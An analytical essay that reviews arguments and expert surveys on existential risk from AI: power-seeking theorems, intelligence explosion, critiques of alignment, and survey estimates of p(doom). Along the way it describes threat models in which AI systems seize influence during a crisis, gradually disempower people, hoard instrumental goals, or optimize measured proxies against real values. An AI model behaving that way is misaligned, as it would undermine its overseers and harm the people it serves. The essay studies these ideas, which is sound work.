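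Here R(*s*) is the reward in the current state, V*(*s*) is the value of acting optimally from *s* onwards, and E is the average over all the rewards the agent might have. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves only future rewards, and the fraction stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options have at least as much power under most ways of assigning rewards. For example, suppose an agent that cares about the long run can either switch itself off for good or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. The three states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and being off has the highest reward in only two of the six possible orders. In the other four, the agent does better by staying on.

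Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the off state with a large closed network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. If there are eight of these and two in the room, the best state is among the eight in 80% of the possible rankings, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to count sheep forever. Thorstad argues that the danger is easy to avoid if agents would do this, and that if a clever agent would instead see that counting sheep is no better than being off, the number of states is not a good guide to what it would do.

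People also don't pick an AI's goals at random. Thorstad points out that there are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but this doesn't make him likely to harm her. He concludes that the argument needs specific assumptions about how people will build and train AI, which can't come from a general theory of rational agents. The argument does reflect training in decision theory, since decision theorists usually take an agent's goals as given and don't ask how the agent acquired them.

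AI researchers do have some evidence about how systems acquire goals. In one experiment, they trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to pursue the keys for their own sake. When there were many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad objects that such examples often rely on very simple systems, whereas language models understand much about morality. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, told him that it wouldn't give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. That is weak evidence, because describing the right action is much easier than reliably taking it, and some AI agents have already acted maliciously.

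### Machines that improve themselves

People who worked with computers were also the first to suggest that a machine could quickly make itself far more intelligent. Grba traces the idea to the computer scientist John von Neumann, who considered it in the mid-1940s but rejected it. Two decades later Jack Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, described an "intelligence explosion", and writers such as Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author, later developed the idea. The idea comes naturally to programmers because they can copy a program almost instantly and start using an improved version the same day.

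Whether improvement would speed up depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose that whenever an AI's ability doubles, it does research twice as fast, but the next doubling requires *r* times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes *r*/2 times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three, so any number of doublings would fit into two years. If *r* is 2, every doubling takes a year, and if *r* is more than 2, each doubling takes longer than the last.

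Thorstad argues in another paper, which Bareis and colleagues discuss, that research productivity is falling and that engineers will find it ever harder to shrink transistors. In effect, he claims that *r* is high. This criticism is much more useful than saying that the idea came from programmers, because people can check it against the record of AI research.

Economists use growth models too, and they have often reached different conclusions. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated the subject with Yudkowsky, who was self-taught in AI. Hanson expected AI to speed up growth across the whole economy, as farming and industry had done, while Yudkowsky thought a single system could quickly outpace everyone else. Their disagreement fits the theory that people reason with the tools they know best, but Bareis and colleagues cite the two men as if they had made the same argument.

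Some people who know software well don't believe in an intelligence explosion either. Chiang, who has worked as a technical writer, argued against it in a New Yorker essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" (listed in Locus' *Blinks*, 2021). One of his examples is a compiler, a program that turns human-written code into machine instructions. A good compiler can make a faster version of itself, but repeating this achieves nothing more. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues similarly point out that language models like ChatGPT don't learn from their conversations, because their internal settings stay fixed after training. But an AI that never changes could still help researchers design a better one, which is all the scenario requires.

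Nielsen mentions a complaint that fits the charge better. The complaint is that many people who expect AI to speed up science dramatically have done little science themselves, and don't always realise how much scientists have to observe rather than deduce. Some observations take years, no matter how clever the observer is. Nielsen still expects AI to speed science up a great deal, partly because robots could collect data much faster than people, though he thinks new bottlenecks would appear. The complaint is plausible but unproven. One could test it by asking programmers and laboratory scientists how much faster their own work would go with unlimited intelligent help.

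### Alignment research as the remedy

Computer scientists propose more computer science, as Abbott's theory of professions would predict. Chiang thinks they also enjoy it, because making AI friendly is a more entertaining puzzle than regulating companies. He would rather make companies behave better, and finds it ironic that people hope to align machines with human goals after doing nothing to align Facebook or Amazon with the public good.

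More specifically, Grba criticizes Russell and others for writing as if human interests were universal and free of conflict. If people want incompatible things, somebody has to decide whose goals the AI should pursue, and no algorithm can make that choice fair. This is a strong objection to alignment as a complete solution, but a weaker one to alignment as a way to prevent extinction, since very few people want extinction.

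In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) show how varied technical safety research has become. They searched the same two databases as Bareis and colleagues, finishing on 1 November 2023, and found 2,666 papers. They added 117 by following citations from 11 influential works, kept 383 after screening, and sorted these into eight types of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, faulty or unusual data that can lead a system to make mistakes. Other common subjects were monitoring AI systems and specifying a system's purpose correctly. Only some of the papers in the smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, directly discussed existential risk.

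The two reviews give very different impressions of research on AI's dangers, largely because of their search terms. Bareis and colleagues searched for work on extinction and found speculation. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found engineering research by searching for words like "safe" and "robust". Neither team covered the online forums where the existential-risk community develops much of its thinking, so Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review doesn't show that this community has broadened its interests.

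The papers cover a wide range of dangers, but this doesn't quite answer the critics, because most of the remedies are algorithms, simulations and other technical methods. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say researchers still need to work out how to bring social and political questions into technical safety work.

The critics are right that alignment researchers work on technical remedies, but people who fear a catastrophe also call for other measures. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Such a pause would require agreement between companies or action by governments.

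### Other ways for AI to go wrong

The standard scenario is also only one of several that the community discusses. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett of people who work on AI safety and governance. The survey covered five scenarios. The first was a sudden superintelligence. In the second, AI systems behave well until a crisis lets them seize influence. The third was a gradual failure in which AI improves the numbers we measure while neglecting what we value. For example, an AI police officer told to reduce crime might make crimes harder to report. The other two were a war between countries over AI, and deliberate misuse, such as by terrorists or by a dictatorship that uses AI to crush dissent permanently.

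The respondents considered these five about equally likely. However, people who worked on policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, while people in technical jobs worried more about badly chosen goals. Judging by the graphs, the difference was roughly 10% versus 15%. The critics would predict this difference, but it is small, and people may have chosen their jobs because of their worries. All the respondents belonged to a community that reads the same arguments, so the gap might be larger among people who don't.

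The charge fits the scenario writers better than it fits the respondents. Paul Christiano, a machine-learning researcher, described the scenarios in which AI systems seize influence or optimize for the wrong measures. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, described the war scenario. Each wrote about a danger close to his own subject, but a community that includes both of them is less likely to overlook either one.

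Its members have since written more about institutions. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a "gradual disempowerment" in which governments and companies stop needing human workers and so stop serving human interests, without a machine takeover. Another group, led by Tom Davidson, examined how a few people could use AI to seize control of a country. Both works came out too late to be included in Bareis and colleagues' search. Nielsen also thinks it is a mistake to focus on whether AI will obey, because a perfectly obedient system could do enormous harm for a dictator or a doomsday cult.

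## How many AI researchers share the worry, and who carries it into public debate?

Few members of the public have read Carlsmith or Christiano. In the 2010s they were more likely to hear that AI might end humanity from Stephen Hawking or Elon Musk. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) calls such commentators "expanding experts" because they speak beyond the fields they know. Galanos compiled a chronology of their press statements between 2014 and 2018 and traced their influence on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. AI experts were largely missing from these debates, so Galanos recommends including them in policymaking.

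A chronology is weak evidence of influence. If a celebrity gives a warning one year and a parliamentary committee repeats it the next, the committee may have listened to the celebrity, or both may have read Bostrom. We also can't learn from the documents what the missing experts would have said.

AI researchers weren't entirely missing from the public debate. In May 2014 Hawking and three co-authors wrote in The Independent that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". One of the four was the AI researcher Stuart Russell, as a University of Nottingham blog post points out. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) answered the impression that only public figures were worried by directing readers to a review by Scott Alexander, who had collected the opinions of highly cited professors and respected scientists in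 industry. Alexander's list can show that some leading researchers take the danger seriously, but it can't show how many do, because he chose whom to include.

Galanos's description also fits less well now that Hinton and Bengio, who are both experts in AI, are among the best-known people giving the warning.

### A community with its own forums and prizes

Galanos also wanted someone to study the new institutes for research on future risks and the networks between the famous people who gave the warnings. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues did related work in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the distant future have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting,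 research papers, and prize competitions.

These activities reinforce one another. Ahmed's team imagine a computer science student who joins a club that reads books like Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. She finds the online forums, decides on a career in reducing the risks of AI, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In her spare time she reads safety research posted on the same forums. By then the community has influenced both her beliefs and the job where she acts on them.

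Money also helps the community. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to its causes through the FTX Future Fund. The fund closed when his exchange went bankrupt, but the community survived.

This explains how a belief can spread and last, but physicists and STS scholars also have reading groups, career advice and prizes. Ahmed and her colleagues describe one community in depth but not its rivals, so we can't tell whether its members check one another's work less carefully than other researchers do. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that people who worry about existential risk do differ in having built much of their intellectual world outside universities. This freed them from academia's baggage but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths.

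They also don't all describe the same danger. *From Paperclips to Bombs* examines 884 posts on the forum LessWrong from the year before and the year after ChatGPT came out. It identifies two main ways of describing the risk, only one of which the researchers call "abstract".

None of this tells us how many AI researchers agree with the community. For that, somebody has to ask them.

### Asking for a probability

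In October 2023 Katja Grace's team at AI Impacts wrote to everyone they could reach who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. The 2,778 replies made this the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. The team asked each person one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

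| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of all respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

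The last figure in the table is higher than the first, even though losing control of an AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction. Different people answered each question, but the team assigned them at random, and the 2022 survey produced the same two medians. Mentioning a specific cause seems to make the outcome easier to imagine, and people then think it's more likely.

About 68% of the respondents thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. More than half said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research. Of 11 traits that some AI systems might have by 2043, respondents considered taking actions to gain power the least likely, although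 that trait is central to the standard scenario. Yet 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. The typical respondent seems to view AI favorably overall while regarding extinction as a real but unlikely outcome.

We also don't know how much of the 5% is about extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which answers criticisms of the survey, Grace says that some respondents had other disasters in mind and that AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. Reporting the result as a 5% chance of everyone dying therefore overstates what the researchers said.

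### One in twenty or one in fifteen million

A more serious problem is that people may not have a stable number in mind. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 American college graduates. When it asked them for percentages, their median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey, the institute first showed people ten examples of probabilities, many of them low, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States. It then asked them to fill in the X in "1-in-X". This time the median estimate was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

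Since 5% is 1 in 20, the first estimate fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000. Grace and colleagues describe the difference as nearly six orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

The institute changed two things at once, so we can't tell whether the low answers came from the odds or from the examples. People often see percentages used for fairly likely events, such as rain or an election result, and odds for very unlikely ones, such as winning a lottery. Someone who meant "possible, but very unlikely" could have chosen 2% in the first survey and one in many millions in the second. The examples would also have drawn people towards tiny numbers, so the lower estimates aren't necessarily more accurate.

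Grace gives several reasons to doubt that AI researchers' estimates would shift as easily. If a researcher's real estimate were one in a million and she felt she had to round it to a whole percentage, she would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, which would be a strange way to express a tiny chance. Those who had thought a lot about the subject also gave somewhat higher figures than the rest, although they had presumably come across other unlikely dangers too.

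The first reply deals with rounding, but not with people who choose a number because it sounds about right. The last reply is better, though people who think a lot about AI risk may also have learned which numbers others use. AI Impacts notes that only one study is known to have found such an enormous effect. The next step is to repeat the experiment with AI researchers. Until somebody does, we can be fairly confident that many of them consider an AI catastrophe possible, but much less confident that they would defend an estimate of 5% over one of 0.5%.

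### Asking for the biggest worry

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers a different question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and let them answer in their own words. They sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into about 50 categories and put 3.4% under existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses.

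The team present this as a "corrective" to the attention that extinction gets. But the size of the share depends on which categories are counted. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). One answer in the disempowerment category was about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, which is close to the outcome in Grace's question. Together with extinction, these three categories make up 10.4%, almost the same share as malicious use.

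That total is a maximum, because the team could give each answer up to three codes, and some answers may have had more than one of these four. If the four overlapped completely, the true share would be only 4%. But the overlap was probably small. The percentages for all the categories add up to about 137%, so the average answer had fewer than 1.5 codes. The team also report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, and those four categories add up to 26.8%. If the categories about advanced AI overlapped to a similar degree, they would cover nearly 10% of answers.

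Not all of those answers were about extinction. One person in the alignment category worried about people making high-stakes decisions with AI "without knowing that is aligned with our interests", which could apply to decisions at a bank or a hospital. One answer in the advanced AI category was "I think the most interesting one is AGI", which does not sound like a worry. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental work.) On the other hand, a fear that terrorists would use AI to make a pandemic would have been counted under malicious use. It seems fair to say that between 3% and 10% of researchers named losing control of advanced AI, or something like it, as their greatest worry.

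Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges that it involved subjective judgement. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, she also says the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about control or alignment. She thinks the language of existential risk has spread from a niche Silicon Valley ideology into the mainstream.

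### Why both results can be right

The two surveys are compatible because they asked different questions. Suppose a researcher thinks there's a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction and a 95% chance that it will flood the internet with misinformation. If Grace asks her about extinction, she says 5%. If the UCL team ask her what worries her most, she may well say misinformation, without having changed her estimate of extinction.

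Grace's survey supports this explanation. The team asked 1,345 of the respondents how much concern each of 11 possible problems with AI deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern according to 86% of them, and 79% said the same about the manipulation of public opinion. For dangerous groups making powerful tools and for authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, the figure was 73%. So researchers whose median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5% were also very worried about the everyday harms that came near the top in the UCL survey.

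A critic could still ask why extinction isn't everybody's answer. A 5% chance of eight billion deaths is 400 million expected deaths, more than misinformation is ever likely to cause. If most researchers believe the 5%, it's strange that so few mention it unless asked. This is a good point, and it fits the wording experiment, since for many researchers the 5% may be a figure they produce on request rather than a belief that occupies them day to day. But people usually worry about what they have seen happen, not about whatever scores highest when they multiply probabilities by deaths, and by 2024 researchers had seen plenty of misinformation.

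An open question also measures how quickly a subject comes to mind. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked the public an open question about threats to human survival, about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people mentioned AI. Rethink Priorities points out that open questions pick up what people think of spontaneously and keep them from choosing a risk they had never considered. This helps if we want to know what people talk and worry about, but it makes open questions less useful for learning what they would conclude after thinking about a particular danger.

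The UCL team is only partly right that asking for extinction probabilities hides the variety of researchers' views. Grace's team published the spread of answers, which showed that 64% of respondents gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. They also asked about other harms, but had to choose them in advance. The UCL researchers found that 5.1% of answers were about hype and 5.4% about the public misunderstanding AI, worries that a list written in advance could easily leave out.

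Both surveys also bear on the charge that experts exaggerate the dangers of their own subject. The UCL team compared its results with a survey of the British public. Only 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Asked to choose from a list of harms, both groups put disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime in their top three. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries, but training in AI doesn't seem to make people more afraid of AI in general, or afraid of very different things.

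Working for an AI company doesn't seem to affect researchers' worry much either. Karanam says that about the same share named existential risk in universities and in industry, and the median estimate in Grace's survey was 5% in both. If companies' commercial interests made their researchers talk up the risk of extinction, we would expect a gap. But these were mostly ordinary researchers, and chief executives may have stronger reasons to overstate or understate the risk.

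### Who answered, and who didn't

Most people invited to each survey did not respond. If those who worry about extinction were more likely to reply, the results would overstate how common the worry is.

In reply to this criticism, Grace points out that her team described the survey to researchers as being about "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk, and paid each participant $50. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit when they saw the word "extinction". She concedes that AI safety researchers were probably more likely to take part, but only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines.

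Women were also about two-thirds as likely to respond as researchers in general, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who did their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond and gave higher estimates of the risk, so their under-representation might have slightly lowered the overall estimate.

Her strongest evidence comes from people who had given the subject little or no thought, such as those who said it had come up in conversation a few times. Their median was also 5%, so the overall figure can't be due to enthusiasts.

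But if people who have barely considered the question give the same answer as everybody else, the 5% probably doesn't reflect much expertise. Their agreement is good evidence that the survey wasn't rigged, but weaker evidence about what AI will do. Grace says the forecasts refute the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried, though she doesn't claim that they are reliable. She also says that governments have to bet on some guess about the future, whether or not they admit it.

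AI Impacts also criticises the UCL survey, partly because only 4% of those invited ended up in it, compared with 15% for Grace's. The UCL paper gives its response rate as 7.6%. Of the 99,516 people the team invited, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey, 5,318 finished it, and 4,260 (about 4%) gave responses that the team used. The fairest comparison is between people who finished, about 5% for the UCL survey and 14% for Grace's.

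Grace also objects that the UCL team wasn't transparent about how it chose whom to survey. The team's March 2026 paper answers much of this objection. The researchers collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories on a website for early versions of research, and invited people from that list at random. But they offered no payment, and they say they can assume some self-selection. We don't know which way it would push the result. For example, people annoyed by talk of extinction might have been especially willing to say what really worries them.

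### Does closeness make researchers less certain?

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their survey supports the prediction they took from MacKenzie, that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain. To show this, they would need to compare how close each person is to the technology with how sure that person is.

The team asked how much of each person's job involved AI. Three-quarters said "mostly" and most of the others said "somewhat", but the paper doesn't compare the worries of these groups. The team didn't ask people how certain they were of their answers. They found that researchers worry about many different things, which shows disagreement or variety but not how sure each researcher is.

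The researchers answered "don't know" less often than the public did on questions where both groups had that option. For example, 5% of the researchers and 25% of the British public said they didn't know whether AI companies should be free to train their models on publicly available text and images. That question was about policy rather than how the technology works, so it isn't a good test of the theory either.

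It's also doubtful that the respondents were the people closest to the technology. About 77% worked in universities or research organisations, while companies build the most advanced systems. The sample also included scientists who use AI as a tool in other fields and social scientists who study its effects. A better test would be to ask the engineers who train the largest models, their managers, the investors and the campaigners who oppose them how confident they are in the same few claims.

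### Ignorance, or lack of interest?

Familiarity with the arguments might explain who worries, if closeness to the technology doesn't. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports on a survey of 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. Two-thirds were academics, about one in six worked in industry, and about one in ten were AI safety researchers.

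Field asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, on which Bostrom's argument relies, and scalable oversight, or ways of supervising AI systems that have become more capable than their supervisors. For instrumental convergence, 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well.

People who knew these ideas tended to worry more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were also less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

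Field thinks that much of the scepticism may come from not knowing the research. It is just as natural to suppose that people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it than people who think the danger is silly. Grace's survey has the same ambiguity. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little, but Grace and colleagues say that concern may have led people to think more about the subject.

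The small group of safety researchers makes the correlation harder to interpret. They knew the vocabulary from their work and strongly disagreed that the risks are overstated, so combining them with everyone else would produce some correlation by itself, as with the tournament's experts and superforecasters. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey.

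People can understand an idea without knowing the safety community's name for it. About half of the respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. Field also found that the most concerned people were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts, such as Markov random fields, which represent how variables depend on one another. A sceptic could therefore attribute their concern to unfamiliarity with machine learning, just as others might attribute scepticism to unfamiliarity with safety terms.

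Field also ran a small experiment in which each person read one of four texts, chosen at random, and then rated the same statements again. Three were warnings: an excerpt from Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay about self-replicating technology, and a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. If sceptics simply hadn't heard the arguments, the warnings should have changed some minds.

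People became slightly more concerned, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. That counts a little against the ignorance explanation. But only 87 people reached the survey's last part, so each text had about 22 readers, and they spent less than five minutes on it. Few people would change their view of humanity's future that quickly, even if the argument were excellent.

### More recent surveys

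O'Donovan and colleagues summarise three other surveys published in 2025. In one, Bao, Calice and Brossard surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped them by how much risk and benefit they saw. The largest group, 41%, saw a lot of both, compared with 21% of the public. This fits Grace's finding that many optimists also take the risk of disaster seriously. In another, the Pew Research Center found that experts were more optimistic than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation.

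The third was a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In it, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. Someone who doesn't expect AGI soon has less reason to fear it. In the UCL survey, 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. So researchers disagree about catastrophe partly because they disagree about how far AI will get.

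Researchers may have changed their minds since then, because AI has advanced a great deal since 2024. AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024, but in its reply to critics it said only that the results were "coming soon".

A newer survey covers the existential-risk community itself. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees, who were leaders and prominent thinkers in the field, for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25%, five times the median that AI researchers gave Grace in 2023. However, the summit question wasn't limited to AI, and people who expect a catastrophe are much more likely to attend a summit about preventing one. Journalists who ask "the experts" will get very different answers depending on which of these groups they call.

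## If experts' training explains their estimates, are the estimates wrong?

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy. We would make it if we ignored the summit's figure of 25% because it is what we'd expect from people at a summit on existential security, or if we dismissed an STS scholar's view that the real problem is governance on the same grounds.

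Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of Karl Marx, who apparently had an agonising skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Some people have suggested that the disease was the source of his ideas about alienation. Even if they are right, anyone who wants to refute Marx still has to find flaws in the reasons he gave.

Bostrom may have thought of the paperclip maximiser because philosophers like tidy thought experiments, but we would still have to work out whether a powerful machine with a bad goal would be dangerous. Every belief has a cause, including the belief that AI is harmless, so finding the cause of a belief doesn't show that it is wrong.

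### When the source of a belief matters

If someone tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that AI will cause a catastrophe, though, we have no reason to share her belief, since the coin would have landed the same way whatever the truth was. Kahane calls such a process "off track". Most off-track processes are less random. For example, a doting mother would admire her son just as much if he had done the opposite of what he did, so we learn nothing about him from her praise.

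A debunking argument uses this idea to undermine a belief. Kahane sets it out as two premises and a conclusion:

- **Causal premise:** some process explains why a person holds a belief.
- **Epistemic premise:** that process is off track.
- **Conclusion:** the person's belief is unjustified.

For AI, the charge would be that training in computer science leads people to believe a catastrophe is fairly likely. This is a stronger charge than the genetic fallacy, because it implies that computer scientists would expect a catastrophe whether or not one was coming.

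The causal premise is hard to establish, because an off-track process debunks a belief only if it explains the belief so completely that evidence played no real part. Kahane points out that if Einstein had been a more talented musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity. That's no reason to doubt relativity, because once Einstein became a physicist he had good grounds for believing it. Similarly, training might explain why a machine-learning researcher noticed the problem of bad objectives without explaining why she thinks it could kill everyone.

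The evidence so far suggests that training rarely explains much of the difference between experts' estimates. Hinton and LeCun share a field but disagree sharply about AI risk, and the background of nanotechnology experts, including their field and employer, accounted for only 7.9% of the variation in their risk ratings. Something else explains the rest, but it could also mislead experts. A gloomy temperament, for example, is no better a guide to AI risk than a degree in computer science.

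Kahane says debunking works best where people run out of reasons and have to rely on intuition. He is writing mainly about ethics, but something similar happens with p(doom). A researcher can give reasons that others can check for thinking that AI systems will pursue goals their makers didn't intend. But when she turns those reasons into 20% rather than 2%, she is mostly relying on a feeling about how they add up. So the charge casts more doubt on her number than on her argument.

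Even a successful debunking argument wouldn't show that the belief was false. Losing her grounds for saying 20% wouldn't give our researcher grounds for saying 0.1%. Kahane adds that there may be debunking explanations for both sides of a dispute.

There may also be several explanations for the same side's estimates. Agar and Vilaça, in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, blame storytelling instead of training. They think Skynet, the hostile AI in the Terminator films, has a kind of charisma that stops people from evaluating the risk rationally. They also think people have a limited capacity for worry, so those who worry about Skynet may worry too little about climate change, which makes a duller story.

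Films might explain why the public is interested in killer AI, but that is an alternative to the explanation that experts' fears come from their training. If films cause the fear, computer scientists should be no more frightened than anyone else who has seen them.

### Oxford, Harvard and pet therapy

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it. (The distinction separates sentences that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from sentences true because of how the world is.) Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found this disturbing, since having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

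*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) discusses when learning that something like education influenced a belief should change someone's mind. It can't always do so, because upbringing and education influence almost everything we believe, and we would have to give up nearly all of it. But sometimes it should. Vavova imagines an experiment in which you read some data and become convinced that pet therapy helps elderly patients. The experimenters then tell you that they had subliminally primed half the participants to believe this, and can't say which half you were in.

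You now have a reason to doubt your own reading of the data, and you can't remove it by relying on that reading. So it would be a mistake to reply that pet therapy obviously works and that you were lucky not to be primed. The experimenter might conceivably have been primed too, but has no particular reason to think so and needn't worry.

Vavova concludes that we should revise a belief to the extent that we have good independent reason to think we are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief or the arguments that led us to it. Vavova rejects a stricter rule, under which we would have to give up any belief unless we could independently show that we were reliable. Nobody could pass that test, because we would have to rule out being brains in vats.

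A researcher's training could always have misled her, but a critic needs evidence that it probably did. The cases involving earlier technologies don't provide that evidence, because specialists who thought in terms of their own field underestimated the fires nuclear weapons would cause, overestimated the danger of recombinant DNA, and were right about ozone.

Disagreement between equally good judges can be a reason to doubt an estimate. Cohen thought Oxford and Harvard were about equally good, yet their students came to hold opposite beliefs. At least one of the universities was therefore misleading its students, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. An AI specialist in the 2022 tournament was in a similar position if she thought the superforecasters weighed evidence as well as her own group did. They thought extinction from AI was far less likely, which gave her a reason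 to lower her estimate, and a superforecaster who respected the specialists had an equally good reason to raise his.

Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, argues that there is sometimes more than one rational response to the same evidence, and that some of the worries raised by Cohen's kind of discovery then disappear. One person may give more weight to abstract arguments about AI and another to the history of technology, without either being irrational. Vavova replies that people can still break their own standards, and that learning what influenced them may reveal this. Schoenfield's view is also less reassuring for a government than for a philosopher, because a government must still choose between two policies when both are rational.

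Yarandi (2023) suggests a milder response for what he calls "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief is worrying but doesn't justify giving it up. The person then has a reason to do something about the worry, such as looking into the matter further. That seems about right for a researcher who has just learned that her colleagues all read the same books at university.

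### An invented example

We have so far considered what experts should believe about themselves. The rest of us have to decide how much their agreement should influence us, and that depends on how they became experts.

Kahane mentions Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imagined device that could give people any pleasant experience they liked. Most philosophers think the thought experiment refutes hedonism, the view that pleasure is all that matters in a life. Tim Mulgan points out that many undergraduates don't find it convincing, but that few of those go on to become philosophers. The agreement among philosophers is therefore weaker evidence against hedonism than it looks.

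The same thing could happen in research on AI risk, and a made-up example shows how strong the effect might be. Suppose 1,000 people know the arguments about AI, and 60% of them would judge the risk serious if it is real, compared with 40% if it isn't. Their judgement is then only slightly better than a coin toss. Suppose also that 20% of those who judge the risk serious go to work on it, compared with 1% of everyone else.

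| Invented numbers | The risk is real | The risk isn't real |
|---|---|---|
| Worried people | 600 | 400 |
| Other people | 400 | 600 |
| Worried people who join the field | 120 | 80 |
| Others who join the field | 4 | 6 |
| Share of specialists who are worried | 97% | 93% |

Almost all specialists are worried whether or not the risk is real. To see how much we learn from meeting a worried specialist, we divide the probability of meeting one if the risk is real by the probability if it isn't. That gives 97/93, or about 1.04. A ratio of 1 would mean we had learned nothing.

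For a worried person picked at random from the original 1,000, the ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. If we pick only from people who stayed out of the field, it's slightly higher, at about 1.6. Someone who initially gave the risk a 10% chance of being real should go up to 14% after hearing from this person, but only to 10.4% after hearing from the specialist. About ten worried specialists, judging independently, would count for as much as one worried outsider.

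A specialist who isn't worried is much more informative. Only 3% of specialists are unworried if the risk is real, compared with 7% if it isn't, so meeting an unworried one should lower the 10% to about 5%.

These results depend on how strongly worry draws people into the field. If worried people were only twice as likely as others to join, the ratio for a worried specialist would be about 1.3. Nobody seems to have measured how much more likely they are. The difference is probably large for those who work on extinction from AI, since there's little reason to take such a job if you think the danger is imaginary. It must be much smaller for AI researchers in general, most of whom joined because they found AI interesting or it paid well. This is a good reason to give more weight to the 5% median in Grace's survey than to the 25% from the summit.

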